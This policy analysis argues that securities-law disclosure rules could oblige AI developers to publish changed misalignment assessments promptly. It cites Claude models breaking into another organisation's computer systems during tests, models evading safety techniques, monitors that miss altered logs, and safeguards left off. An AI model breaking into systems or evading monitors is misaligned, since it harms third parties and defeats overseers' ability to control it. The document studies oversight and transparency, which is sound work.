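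His proposal deals mainly with harms that people have already suffered, and an annual statement could be almost a year out of date. To be useful for misalignment, the statement would need to include the company's current assessment, and the company would have to amend it when that assessment changed.

### Who should receive the news

Even when a change matters to the public, the developer should not necessarily publish everything about it. While Anthropic's biological-weapon filters were off for contractors, a detailed public notice would have shown attackers which jobs could give them unfiltered access. Developers also have commercial reasons to stay silent. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic told investors its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

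Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose sharing different information with different recipients. Only governments would receive details of how developers train their models, including plans for upcoming training runs. Risk assessments, incidents, near misses and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute information of their own. Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap, because a method for aligning a model can be both a safeguard and a trade secret.

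They also require a government recipient to be able to keep secrets, understand what it receives, act on it with adequate staff and legal powers, and remain impartial. Few agencies meet all four conditions. AI safety institutes, for example, can test models but cannot impose fines, and their access may depend on the developer's consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute in September 2026.

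A confidential report can reach an agency quickly and include details that would be dangerous to publish. But customers cannot use it to decide whether to trust a model, and if the agency does nothing, voters may never find out that it received the report.

Publication and confidential reporting both depend on the developer to write an honest account. An embedded evaluator, an outside specialist working inside the company, can examine the evidence directly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release misses dangers that arise during training and internal use. Inside access would help in a case like Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, and evaluators might learn that staff disagreed about a rating long before the company published a new one.

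In September 2026 Amodei promised to give evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic began the following month with six people from METR. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions. It can, however, require redactions of sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

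Deeper access gave METR better evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but readers could check less of it. According to the assessment, Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it identifies.

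In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise but welcomes the choice of evaluators, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

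The terms differ between evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which OpenAI must approve the staff and any request for more access. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models.

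| Arrangement | Who sees the fuller evidence | What the public gets | What the developer can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic's staff and any outside reviewers | A redacted report | Whatever Anthropic redacts, with a brief reason |
| Summaries of internal-use risk for US states | State agencies | No right to see them | Anything outside the required summary |
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff | METR's conclusions and whether they depend on redacted evidence | Sensitive evidence, but not the conclusions |
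| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six Apollo staff | Two reports that explain the limits on Apollo's work | Confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce's staff; a board safety committee gets the unredacted findings | A report on released models only | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

If Transluce found that an internal model was much more dangerous than OpenAI had thought, it could tell the board's safety committee but not the public. Embedded evaluators reduce the risk that a developer will deceive itself or its directors, but they can warn the public early only if their contracts allow it.

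Evaluators also lack a bank supervisor's legal powers. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and has no authority except what Anthropic could revoke. The objection about authority is the hardest to answer while access remains voluntary. A law could give evaluators a right of access and require them to tell a regulator when they believe a published assessment is no longer accurate.

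### A reasonable safety researcher

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy suggests another reader whose view might define materiality. It lets the company redact a risk report for reasons that include complying with the law, protecting intellectual property or privacy, and keeping dangerous information from the public. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to explain it briefly.

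Under section 3.6, a report is "significantly redacted" if it omits information that "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important" in evaluating the overall risk. The omission must also prevent someone reading only the public version from meaningfully assessing whether they agree with the conclusions. If such a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic must get a full outside review. The reviewer sees a nearly unredacted version and comments publicly, including on whether any redaction was material to a disagreement with Anthropic.

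This clause only determines when outside review becomes compulsory. It does not require Anthropic to publish the missing information. Anthropic's own executives, board or trust decide whether a report meets the definition. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and can object.

The wording is still very close to the securities standard, but it replaces the investor with a safety researcher. In the trillion-dollar example, a researcher would care about a fivefold rise in the chance of a million deaths regardless of what the company was worth. The same standard could apply to Anthropic, OpenAI and a private Chinese developer. A researcher would also understand, as many investors would not, why a saturated test or a narrower definition of misalignment matters.

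But investors have a decision to make, which helps courts separate important facts from interesting ones. A researcher evaluating risk may find almost any new result important, and would have less reason than a shareholder to object to receiving too much information. Researchers also disagree deeply about how dangerous AI is, so each side in a lawsuit could find a reasonable one to support it. Investors disagree too, but a court can look at the share price for evidence of what they cared about, as it could after the television report about Zicam, and there is no comparable record of what safety researchers think.

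A legislature could partly address this by treating a change as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable independent safety researcher would consider it important when advising customers, governments or others at risk on what to do. The missing contractor filters would meet this standard, but a small change in one test score usually would not.

The developer would still apply the standard first, as companies do in securities law. When staff revised an assessment and the company decided that the change was immaterial, an embedded evaluator could record in writing whether they agreed. A regulator or court could then compare two judgements made at the time, at least one of them by someone who owned no shares in the company.

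## When the clock starts and when disclosure may wait

A four-day deadline does little to prevent delay if the company can choose when the four days begin. After deciding which changes in an assessment are material, a legislature must also specify when the deadline starts to run and whether anyone may pause it.

US securities law mostly avoids the problem by listing the events that require disclosure. A company generally has four business days after a listed event to file a Form 8-K. If a finance chief gives notice on a Tuesday, the filing is due the following Monday. Filing other news under Item 8.01, "Other Events", is optional, so it has no deadline.

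Two items on the form are harder to date because each depends on a judgement made by people inside the company. Item 1.05 covers cyberattacks, and Item 4.02 covers published accounts that turn out to be unreliable.

### Item 1.05: the clock starts with a decision

Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material. The report must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely impact on the business. The rule took effect for most companies on 18 December 2023, according to Paul, Weiss' *SEC Staff Clarifies Form 8-K Reporting Requirements for Cyber Incidents* (2024).

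When it adopted its rule on disclosing cyberattacks, the SEC (2023) reasoned that a company will seldom know on the day it discovers an attack whether the attack is material. Some companies wanted the clock to start only after they had contained the damage. The SEC refused because investors need to know about attacks that are still going on. Others wanted to report attacks in their quarterly and annual reports. The SEC objected that if two companies suffered similar attacks, one early in a quarter and one at the end, investors would hear of both at about the same time. The coverage dates of Anthropic's risk reports have the same effect on news about its models.

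Because a company could still postpone the decision that starts the clock, Item 1.05 requires it to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. For example, the SEC counts it as unreasonable delay if a board committee puts off its meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene, or if a company tries to gain time by extending its deadlines for rating an incident's severity or changing its criteria for telling management. A company also cannot wait until it fully understands the incident. If attackers have reached its most valuable systems, it may know enough to call the attack material while the investigation continues.

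The first filing can be incomplete. According to the instructions that Holland & Knight (2023) reproduce, a company must say what information is missing and add it within four business days of obtaining it. The company can leave out technical details that would hinder its response, but must still disclose that the attack happened.

### What companies have filed

Paul, Weiss note that many of the first companies to file under Item 1.05 said they had not yet determined whether their incident was material. They may have been trying to be careful, but investors could no longer assume that an Item 1.05 filing meant serious trouble. In May 2024 Gerding, the head of the SEC's corporate finance division, encouraged companies to report such incidents under another item, such as Item 8.01 (*Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*, 2024). A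 month later, he addressed some companies' mistaken belief that, after filing, they could not privately tell customers or suppliers more than the filing contained (*Selective Disclosure of Information Regarding Cybersecurity Incidents*, 2024).

Greenberg Traurig counted 41 companies that had reported a new incident since April 2024, a small number for a market with thousands of listed companies. Of these, 26 used Item 8.01, which has no deadline and no required contents, and 15 used Item 1.05. The later amendments mainly confirmed that business was back to normal, and often did not make clear when the company had learned the extra information.

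The vendor guide *Cybersecurity Incidents* describes a 2026 filing under each item. River Financial reported an incident under Item 1.05 on 25 June and then amended the filing three times. Upbound Group used Item 8.01, said its incidents were "not material" on current facts, and promised to reconsider if the facts changed.

If AI developers had the same choice, many would probably do as Upbound did. The public would benefit from getting some news early, but each developer would decide what to say and could call almost any change immaterial while still investigating it.

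SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented when the agency adopted Item 1.05, in a statement titled *Harming Investors and Helping Hackers* (Peirce, 2023). According to RANE, a petition to repeal the rules argues that companies may have to reveal attacks still under way, giving ransomware groups information they can exploit. In April 2026, SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) urged the SEC to repeal Item 1.05 and rely on Item 8.01 and the periodic reports.

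The SEC had not repealed it by January 2026, Bloomberg Government reported, although lawyers expected less aggressive enforcement. Two months earlier the agency had dropped its case against the software company SolarWinds. In May it proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every three, according to PLI. Prompt reports of important events would then matter more, because investors would otherwise wait longer for news. In July, according to Thomson Reuters, the agency was planning a wider reform of its disclosure rules for the autumn, and its chairman, Paul Atkins, favoured letting companies leave out immaterial information even where a rule requires it.

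The SEC would therefore have been sceptical of a new AI item on Form 8-K in 2026. The design of Item 1.05 is still useful to a legislature writing a separate AI law.

### Item 4.02: withdrawing a statement before replacing it

Item 4.02 applies when a company's board, a board committee or an authorised officer concludes that investors should no longer rely on accounts the company has published, because of an error in them. The company has four business days to say which accounts are affected, when it reached this conclusion, what it knows about the facts, and whether it has discussed them with its auditor. It does not have to provide correct figures yet, as those may take months.

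Item 4.02 is the closest parallel in securities law to withdrawing a safety assessment. In August 2026, senior people at Anthropic disagreed about whether to raise the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". Under a rule like Item 4.02, they would first have had to decide the narrower question of whether outsiders should keep relying on the February rating. They might have agreed that outsiders should not, even while disagreeing about the new rating. Anthropic could then have withdrawn the February rating while the debate continued.

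Under Item 4.02's second trigger, if the auditor tells the company that investors should stop relying on an earlier audit report, the company must disclose this within four business days, even if its managers disagree. The company must also ask the auditor to state in a letter whether the disclosure is accurate, and file the letter.

An outside evaluator could have the same power over a developer's assessment. METR sent Anthropic its objections to the February evidence on automated research on 25 March 2026, and they became public on 8 May. If METR's message had started a clock of four business days, Anthropic would have had to disclose the objections by 31 March, 38 days earlier. The comparison is loose because METR had not certified the February report the way an auditor certifies accounts, but evaluators who work inside a developer are moving closer to that role.

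Item 4.02 covers only errors. In US accounting, these include wrong arithmetic, misapplied rules and overlooked facts that existed when the company prepared the accounts. Changing an estimate because of new information is not an error, and the company uses the new estimate from then on. Anthropic's biological-weapon filters would count as an error, since they were already off for contractors when the company published its February report. The break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January would probably count too, because the company had a record of it in its files. Anthropic's change of argument in April, prompted by the greater abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, would count only as a new estimate. An AI rule modelled closely on Item 4.02 would therefore miss most cases in which the models had become more dangerous.

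Companies can also avoid filing under Item 4.02 if managers decide that an error was too small to make the old accounts unreliable. They can then correct the figures in the next regular report. Accountants call this a "little r" restatement. Anthropic did something similar when it used its August report to correct the February rating for known biological and chemical weapons.

### Europe: as soon as possible, but not for every step

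Article 17 of the EU Market Abuse Regulation requires a listed company to publish inside information as soon as possible. It doesn't list specific events or set a fixed number of days. HSF Kramer note that British law has the same basic duty. Inside information is precise, non-public information that would probably have a significant effect on the share price if investors knew it.

The difficulty was that big decisions usually happen in stages. In May 2005 the chief executive of the carmaker Daimler told the chairman of its supervisory board that he intended to leave. The board agreed in July, and Daimler then announced his departure. Investors who had sold their shares between May and the announcement complained, and in 2012 the EU's highest court held that a step on the way to an event can itself be inside information. A company might therefore have to publish, or formally delay publishing,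 news of something not yet settled.

Since 5 June 2026, EU companies have not had to disclose the intermediate steps of a drawn-out process. The duty to disclose starts with the "final event or final circumstance", or earlier if the company can no longer keep the matter confidential (Arthur Cox, 2026). According to Mondaq, the change was meant to spare companies from announcing mere intentions and ongoing negotiations. The older rule still applies in the United Kingdom, so companies listed in both places face increasingly different requirements, A&O Shearman warn.

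Someone must decide which event is final. In May 2025, the EU's securities regulator advised which events should count as final for different types of process, according to Mayer Brown's *ESMA publishes Final Report on changes to MAR inside information disclosure rules* (2025). The European Commission adopted a list on 8 April 2026. According to Jones Day (2026), the list is not exhaustive, so companies must judge unlisted processes themselves and be ready to justify their silence to the authorities.

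A safety evaluation looks like a drawn-out process in which staff design tests, run them, argue about the results, write a draft and send it to executives. If a developer had to publish after each of these steps, it would release unfinished results that the next test might overturn, and staff might stop writing down their concerns. The EU's reasoning supports letting staff finish the evaluation before the developer has to disclose.

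The exemption for intermediate steps should cover a developer's unfinished opinion about a risk, but not an event that has already affected someone or the discovery that a safeguard in use is not working. For example, when a Claude model broke into another organisation's computer system during a test, the break-in was a fact regardless of what rating the evaluation might eventually produce.

Also, unlike a merger, which either happens or collapses, an evaluation may never end, because the developer can always run one more test. If publication depends on a final result, a developer with bad preliminary results has a reason to put off finalizing them, especially when it is about to train a new model that will make the old evaluation look irrelevant.

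### Three places to start the clock

An AI disclosure rule could start the clock when staff first see evidence against a published assessment, when the developer determines that the assessment has changed, or when an executive approves the new one. Anthropic was still private in August 2026 and did not have to file a Form 8-K. Suppose, though, that a law had given it four business days to disclose a changed assessment.

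*First evidence.* Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins on Thursday 30 July, so its staff knew of them by then. A deadline counted from that day would have fallen on Wednesday 5 August, nine days before the new rating appeared. The 30 July announcement would have met the deadline only if staff had confirmed the first break-in on or after 24 July. Anthropic would have had to publish the evidence before saying what it meant for the rating.

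This starting point would have made a much bigger difference for the contractor filters. If staff found the gap by the time they closed it in April, the latest possible deadline was 6 May. The public heard on 14 August, 100 days after that deadline. In August, Anthropic also found a fourth break-in, which it disclosed on 9 September. Even if staff found it on the last day of August, the deadline would have been 4 September.

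Starting the clock at the first evidence would produce many false alarms, since most odd results have an innocent explanation. It would also penalise developers for looking for evidence. Anthropic found the first three break-ins by searching old transcripts, and a company worried about starting the clock might not search. A legislature could instead start the clock when a reasonably careful developer would have found the evidence, a standard lawyers often apply to careless defendants. A regulator would then have to decide whether a careful developer would have noticed the January break-in before August, which is hard to judge when monitoring methods change every few months.

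*Internal determination.* Anthropic has not said on which day it settled on "low", so outsiders cannot tell whether the 14 August report would have been on time. It would have been only if the company decided on or after Monday 10 August. An early draft does not establish the date, because a draft can contain a rating that half the senior staff still oppose.

A developer could exploit such disagreements by saying it had not determined anything yet. The SEC's examples of unreasonable delay would cover the cruder methods, such as cancelling the meeting or rewriting the severity criteria halfway through. They would be harder to apply to a developer that ordered another round of tests after each bad result, because more testing is often right.

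*Executive sign-off.* If executives approved the new rating on the day of publication, a four-day clock would have run until Thursday 20 August, and Anthropic would have disclosed early. This starting point is the easiest to prove, because the signature is dated, but also the easiest to control. An executive can leave a document unread until after a product launch or a share sale, and subordinates who understand this may not send it.

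| Start | Likely date for the August 2026 rating | Latest deadline at four business days | How a developer could delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evidence | 30 July or earlier | 5 August | Search less, or record less |
| Internal determination | Unknown, by 14 August | 20 August | Prolong the testing or the argument |
| Executive sign-off | Probably on or shortly before 14 August | 20 August | Leave the new assessment unsigned |

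Item 1.05 combines the first two. After discovering an incident, a company must decide "without unreasonable delay" whether it is material, and if it is, disclose it within four business days of that decision. The weakness is that the rule sets no outer limit on the time to decide. An AI rule could add one, for instance by giving a developer 30 days from the first credible evidence to decide whether its published assessment still holds. If its staff still disagreed on the thirtieth day, the developer would have to announce that the assessment was under review and explain why, much as a company does under Item 4.02 before it has new figures.

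Under that limit, Anthropic would have published its new misalignment rating on time if its staff first saw credible evidence of the break-ins after mid-July. News of the contractor filters would have been due by 4 June, 71 days before the public heard, allowing 30 days to decide and four business days to publish. The 30-day limit is arbitrary, and a developer would still have some say over what counts as credible. But staff would have to record the date they first took the evidence seriously, and a court could check that date against their messages.

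### Who may stop the clock

Under Item 1.05, a company can delay reporting a sensitive attack only if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and notifies the SEC in writing. The first delay can last up to 30 days and the second up to another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, a third delay can last up to 60 days, but only for national security. Any delay beyond those 120 days requires an order from the SEC.

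AT&T used this exception in 2024. It learned on 19 April that hackers claimed to have copied its customers' call records. The Justice Department approved delays in May and in June, and AT&T told the public on 12 July.

Companies had asked for a broader exception that other agencies could invoke. The SEC left the decision to the Attorney General alone so that the system would be workable, although other agencies can put their case to that office. The SEC also made clear that a company can immediately warn the government or other companies about a threat without starting the four-day clock. Without this assurance, lawyers might have told companies to warn nobody until they were ready to file.

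In the EU, the company itself decides whether to delay publishing inside information. It may do so if immediate disclosure would probably harm its legitimate interests and it can keep the information confidential. Since June 2026, according to Eubelius' *Listing Act*, the information also must not be "in contrast" with the company's latest public announcement on the same matter.

This condition would suit AI assessments well, because a developer whose latest report rates a risk "very low" could not delay disclosing its conclusion that the risk was higher. The previous test, which asked whether the delay would mislead the public, left more room for argument. Eubelius advises companies to be careful about forward-looking statements, and a developer might take that advice too far by publishing assessments so vague that nothing could contrast with them. The condition also does not help during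 a drawn-out process, since a company need not publish the intermediate steps, so a developer could have test results that contradicted its last report and stay silent until the evaluation was complete.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In 2026 AI developers and the US government kept a serious finding about AI capabilities from the public for months, without using any of these procedures. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that the companies had promptly told the government and consulted it closely about "what to disclose and when". The companies did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

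*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the government had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Officials feared that China might steal the work, and the government asked the companies to pause it. It is unclear whether all of them did.

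The public first heard on 2 December, when the NSA said in a joint statement with two other government bodies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, it told the operators of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The weaknesses do not affect the new standards.

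Item 1.05 would not have required Anthropic to report any of this, even after its shares began trading on 19 November. The item covers cybersecurity incidents on the systems a company owns or uses, which do not include finding a weakness in the mathematics of encryption. No other item on Form 8-K covers the discovery that a model can do something dangerous. Yet investors clearly cared. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Disclosure under securities law depends on what a company's news means for its own shareholders, and much of the effect here was on other people's assets.

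There were good reasons to wait. Replacing the encryption in banks, websites and government systems takes years, while a published attack would be useful to criminals immediately. Even the news that a weakness exists can help an attacker decide where to look. The NSA advised operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Within two days, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had inferred from the choice of methods that the secret might be an attack on widely used elliptic curves.

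But waiting also put secrets at risk. The NSA says in its advisory, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. They may have collected several more months of secrets from any organisation that would have changed its encryption in August had it known the facts. Some companies also learned more than others. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, said his company had been briefed and that people should assume the problem affected the two most common types of encryption.

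Soghoian (*Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, 2026) objects that the government named no algorithms and that the experts who knew the details were, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. The public had to piece the story together from hints, some of which may have been wrong. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept them for its own use. There is no public evidence that it did, but the possibility shows why an agency that breaks codes should not be the only one to decide how long a weakness in them stays secret. He argues that the government's process for weighing such decisions favours secrecy and probably does not apply to attacks on the underlying mathematics.

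A developer can sometimes announce that a danger has grown without revealing how to exploit it. In September 2026, while the talks about cryptography were still secret, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest features at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic had gone further in July by publishing attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says neither attack affected any system in use.

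Most changes in a misalignment assessment are closer to OpenAI's announcement than to the secret weaknesses. An attacker learns almost nothing from a rating that moves from "very low" to "low". Delay is easier to justify when the change stems from a weakness someone could exploit, such as a monitor that misses altered logs. Even then, the delay need only last until the developer has repaired the monitor. The cryptographic findings were unusual because the repair required action around the world.

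Even so, the delay could have had a time limit and an official accountable for it. VandeHei thinks the government handled the matter well, but he compares the NSA's involvement to a "secret regulatory regime". He reports that the administration has also rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. Outsiders cannot judge whether the companies delayed too long, because the companies have not said when the delay began.

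In 2022, the SEC received a suggestion that a company hit by a cyberattack file a sealed report while law enforcement investigated, and unseal it when the investigation ended. The SEC did not adopt the idea. An AI developer could similarly file its revised assessment under seal on the day it was due, with the evidence and the reasons for delaying publication. The public would eventually see what the developer had known and when, and officials who extended the delay would know that their reasons would also become public.

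## Warnings that have gone out of date

A company that has warned investors its safeguards "could" fail may leave the warning unchanged after one of them has failed. Readers will then think a failure is only possible when one has already happened. US courts have decided many cases about such warnings, and the resulting rules might cover some changes in a misalignment assessment that are not on any list of reportable events.

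### What a risk factor must contain

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on the contents of filings, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment in it "speculative or risky". The company must put each risk under a descriptive heading and explain how it affects the company or its securities. Item 105 discourages warnings that could apply to any company, and the company must put any it includes at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors". If the risk factors run to more than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages. Anthropic's risk factors fill about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its prospectus, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

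Item 105 does not require a developer to state a probability. A developer can write that its models "could" escape its control, and the sentence is equally true whether the chance is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 10,000.

Companies publish these warnings, called risk factors, in each annual report, and most must describe any material changes in each quarterly report. This is the nearest thing in US securities law to a duty to revise a published risk assessment. If a listed developer's staff discovered in March that a monitor was faulty, the developer would have to decide by its next quarterly report, usually in May, whether its risk factors had materially changed.

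### Saying "could" about something that has happened

From 2015, a software fault in Google+, Google's social network, exposed users' private profile data to outside app developers. Google found the fault in March 2018, during Facebook's own user-data scandal. According to investors who later sued, Google's legal and policy staff warned executives in a memo that disclosure would attract regulators and comparisons with Facebook, and the executives decided not to disclose it. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned in its annual report that privacy and security problems could harm its reputation and business. In its next two quarterly reports, it told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the fault in October 2018, and Alphabet's shares fell.

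In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let the main part of the investors' lawsuit go ahead. It held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as purely hypothetical without telling them that it may already have happened. Google had fixed the fault before Alphabet filed either quarterly report, but the court did not think the fix was enough to defeat the claim, because Google's business depends on users trusting it with their data. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle the case.

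The court went further in *In re Facebook* (2023). Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a researcher's personality quiz. Facebook knew of the misuse by the end of 2015. Its annual report for 2016 warned that improper access to users' data could harm its business and reputation, but did not mention that such access had occurred. Newspapers reported the scale of the misuse in March 2018, and Facebook's shares fell by almost 18% over the following days.

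Facebook argued that it had warned only of harm to its business, and that no such harm had happened when it filed the report. The majority held that the warning could still be misleading because the improper access had already happened, even if Facebook did not yet know how it would affect its business. One judge dissented on this point and accepted Facebook's reading.

Other appeals courts have been closer to the dissent. Globus Medical, which makes spinal implants, warned that losing a distributor could reduce its sales after it had already dropped one. The Third Circuit ruled for the company in 2017 because the investors had not shown that sales were already suffering when it gave the warning. In 2015 the Sixth Circuit went further in an unpublished decision about Yum! Brands, the owner of KFC. It treated risk factors as warnings about future harm that are not meant to tell investors about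 current harm.

The Supreme Court heard argument in Facebook's appeal on 6 November 2024. Sixteen days later it dismissed the appeal as "improvidently granted", meaning that it should not have taken the case, and gave no reasons. The dismissal left the Ninth Circuit's decision in place and the appeals courts divided. In 2025 the Second Circuit, based in New York, revived part of a lawsuit against the exercise-bike company Peloton. Investors said the company had warned of the risk of excess inventory when it already had too much.

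An AI developer would probably prefer the Third Circuit's approach. When one of its models breaks into another organisation's computers, the developer may lose no customers or revenue, so the harm to its business remains hypothetical. In California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, the break-in alone could make an old warning misleading.

All these cases concern events rather than increases in probability. In a 1996 case, a federal judge in New York wrote that a warning does not protect someone who tells a hiking companion there might be a ditch ahead while knowing with near certainty that the Grand Canyon is a foot away. A developer whose estimate of the chance of a catastrophe rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000 is still far from certain that one will happen. Its general warning that a catastrophe "could" happen would remain literally accurate as long as none had happened.

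### Silence, half-truths and old statements

Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored fuel, especially heavy, high-sulphur oil. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency set a strict limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, to take effect in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its filings. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for heavy oil was declining, and its shares fell 41%. Moab Partners, an investor, sued. It argued that an SEC rule required Macquarie to discuss known trends, and that its failure to do so also violated Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements.

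The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024). It held that investors can sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a false statement or a half-truth, but not over a "pure omission", in which a company says nothing on a subject. The Court gave the example of a child who eats a whole cake. Not telling his parents is a pure omission, while telling them he had dessert is a half-truth. The SEC can still take action when a company breaks its disclosure rules, and investors in a share offering have separate rights that cover some omissions.

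This gives developers a reason to write less about their monitoring, because each detail they publish is another statement that a new discovery could contradict.

The law also distinguishes between statements that were wrong when made and statements that became wrong later. Courts widely accept a duty to correct the first kind. A company that makes a factual statement it believes, and later learns that the statement was wrong when made, must correct it within a reasonable time. This duty would be at issue if Anthropic had included its February rating for known biological weapons in a filing to investors, because the filters that the rating relied on were already off for contractors. A court would still have to decide how far the duty applies to the rating, which is an opinion.

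Courts disagree about whether companies have a duty to update statements that were accurate when made. The Seventh Circuit rejected such a duty in a 2001 case about Abbott Laboratories, in which Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that "we do not have a system of continuous disclosure". About a week after Abbott filed its annual report, the Food and Drug Administration sent the company a letter demanding better quality control. The dispute eventually cost Abbott a $100 million penalty. The court held that Abbott had nothing to correct, because the report was accurate when Abbott filed it.

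The Third Circuit was more sympathetic to investors in a 1997 case about Quaker Oats. Quaker had published a guideline that its debt would be in the upper 60s as a percentage of total capital. It then negotiated to buy the drinks company Snapple, and the purchase took the figure to about 80%. The court let investors argue that Quaker should have updated the guideline once it expected to exceed that range. The Second Circuit has also recognised a duty to update some opinions and projections that later events make misleading.

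Quaker's guideline was a statement about its future conduct, so investors had reason to think it still applied. A developer's promise to keep a safeguard in place is similar. A risk rating is harder to classify, especially when the report has a coverage date. Anthropic assessed its models only up to 15 July, and so told readers not to treat its August rating as a continuing assurance. Even a court that accepted a duty to update might find that the rating described the risk on that date, and that Anthropic had promised nothing about later months.

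| What happens | Likely legal position under Rule 10b-5 | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| A company says nothing about a risk | No liability to investors for silence alone | A developer has never described its monitors and finds that one is faulty |
| A company repeats an old warning after the event has happened | Can be a half-truth in the Ninth Circuit; courts elsewhere differ | A developer writes that monitors "may" miss misconduct after one has |
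| A company learns that an earlier factual statement was wrong when made | Duty to correct | Filters that a developer described as active were off |
| Later events overtake a statement that was right when made | Courts disagree on a duty to update | A new model defeats a monitor that worked on its predecessor |

### Anthropic's prospectus

By the time Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, it had disclosed all four Claude break-ins and raised its misalignment rating.

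The prospectus contains hypothetical warnings and reports of past events. The table compares what Anthropic had already made public with passages quoted by Nolan and by ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

| Subject | What Anthropic told investors | Form | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Advanced AI "could" pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Hypothetical, but reports that people inside Anthropic had raised the concern | No catastrophe |
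| Autonomous harm | AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" | Hypothetical | Four break-ins by Claude models, though on a small scale |
| Evading safeguards | Safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" | Reports past events without naming them | Several disclosed failures might fit |
| Broken safeguards | Safeguards "may fail to operate as intended" | Hypothetical | Biological-weapon filters had been off for contractors for almost a year |
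| Control inside the company | Misalignment could lead to "models operating outside of our intended controls" | Hypothetical | The break-ins occurred in Anthropic's own tests |
| Measuring alignment | The ability to measure it "may decline" | Hypothetical, but reports that models had become better at evading some safety techniques | Anthropic had lost confidence in some tests, though these measured research ability |
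| Weapons | The most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help attackers | Reports a fact | Anthropic had said in August that its models might give significant help |

Nolan reports that Anthropic also warned it could lose visibility into its own operations as it relies more on Claude for work such as software engineering. It had arguably lost some already, because it took about seven months to find the January 2026 break-in.

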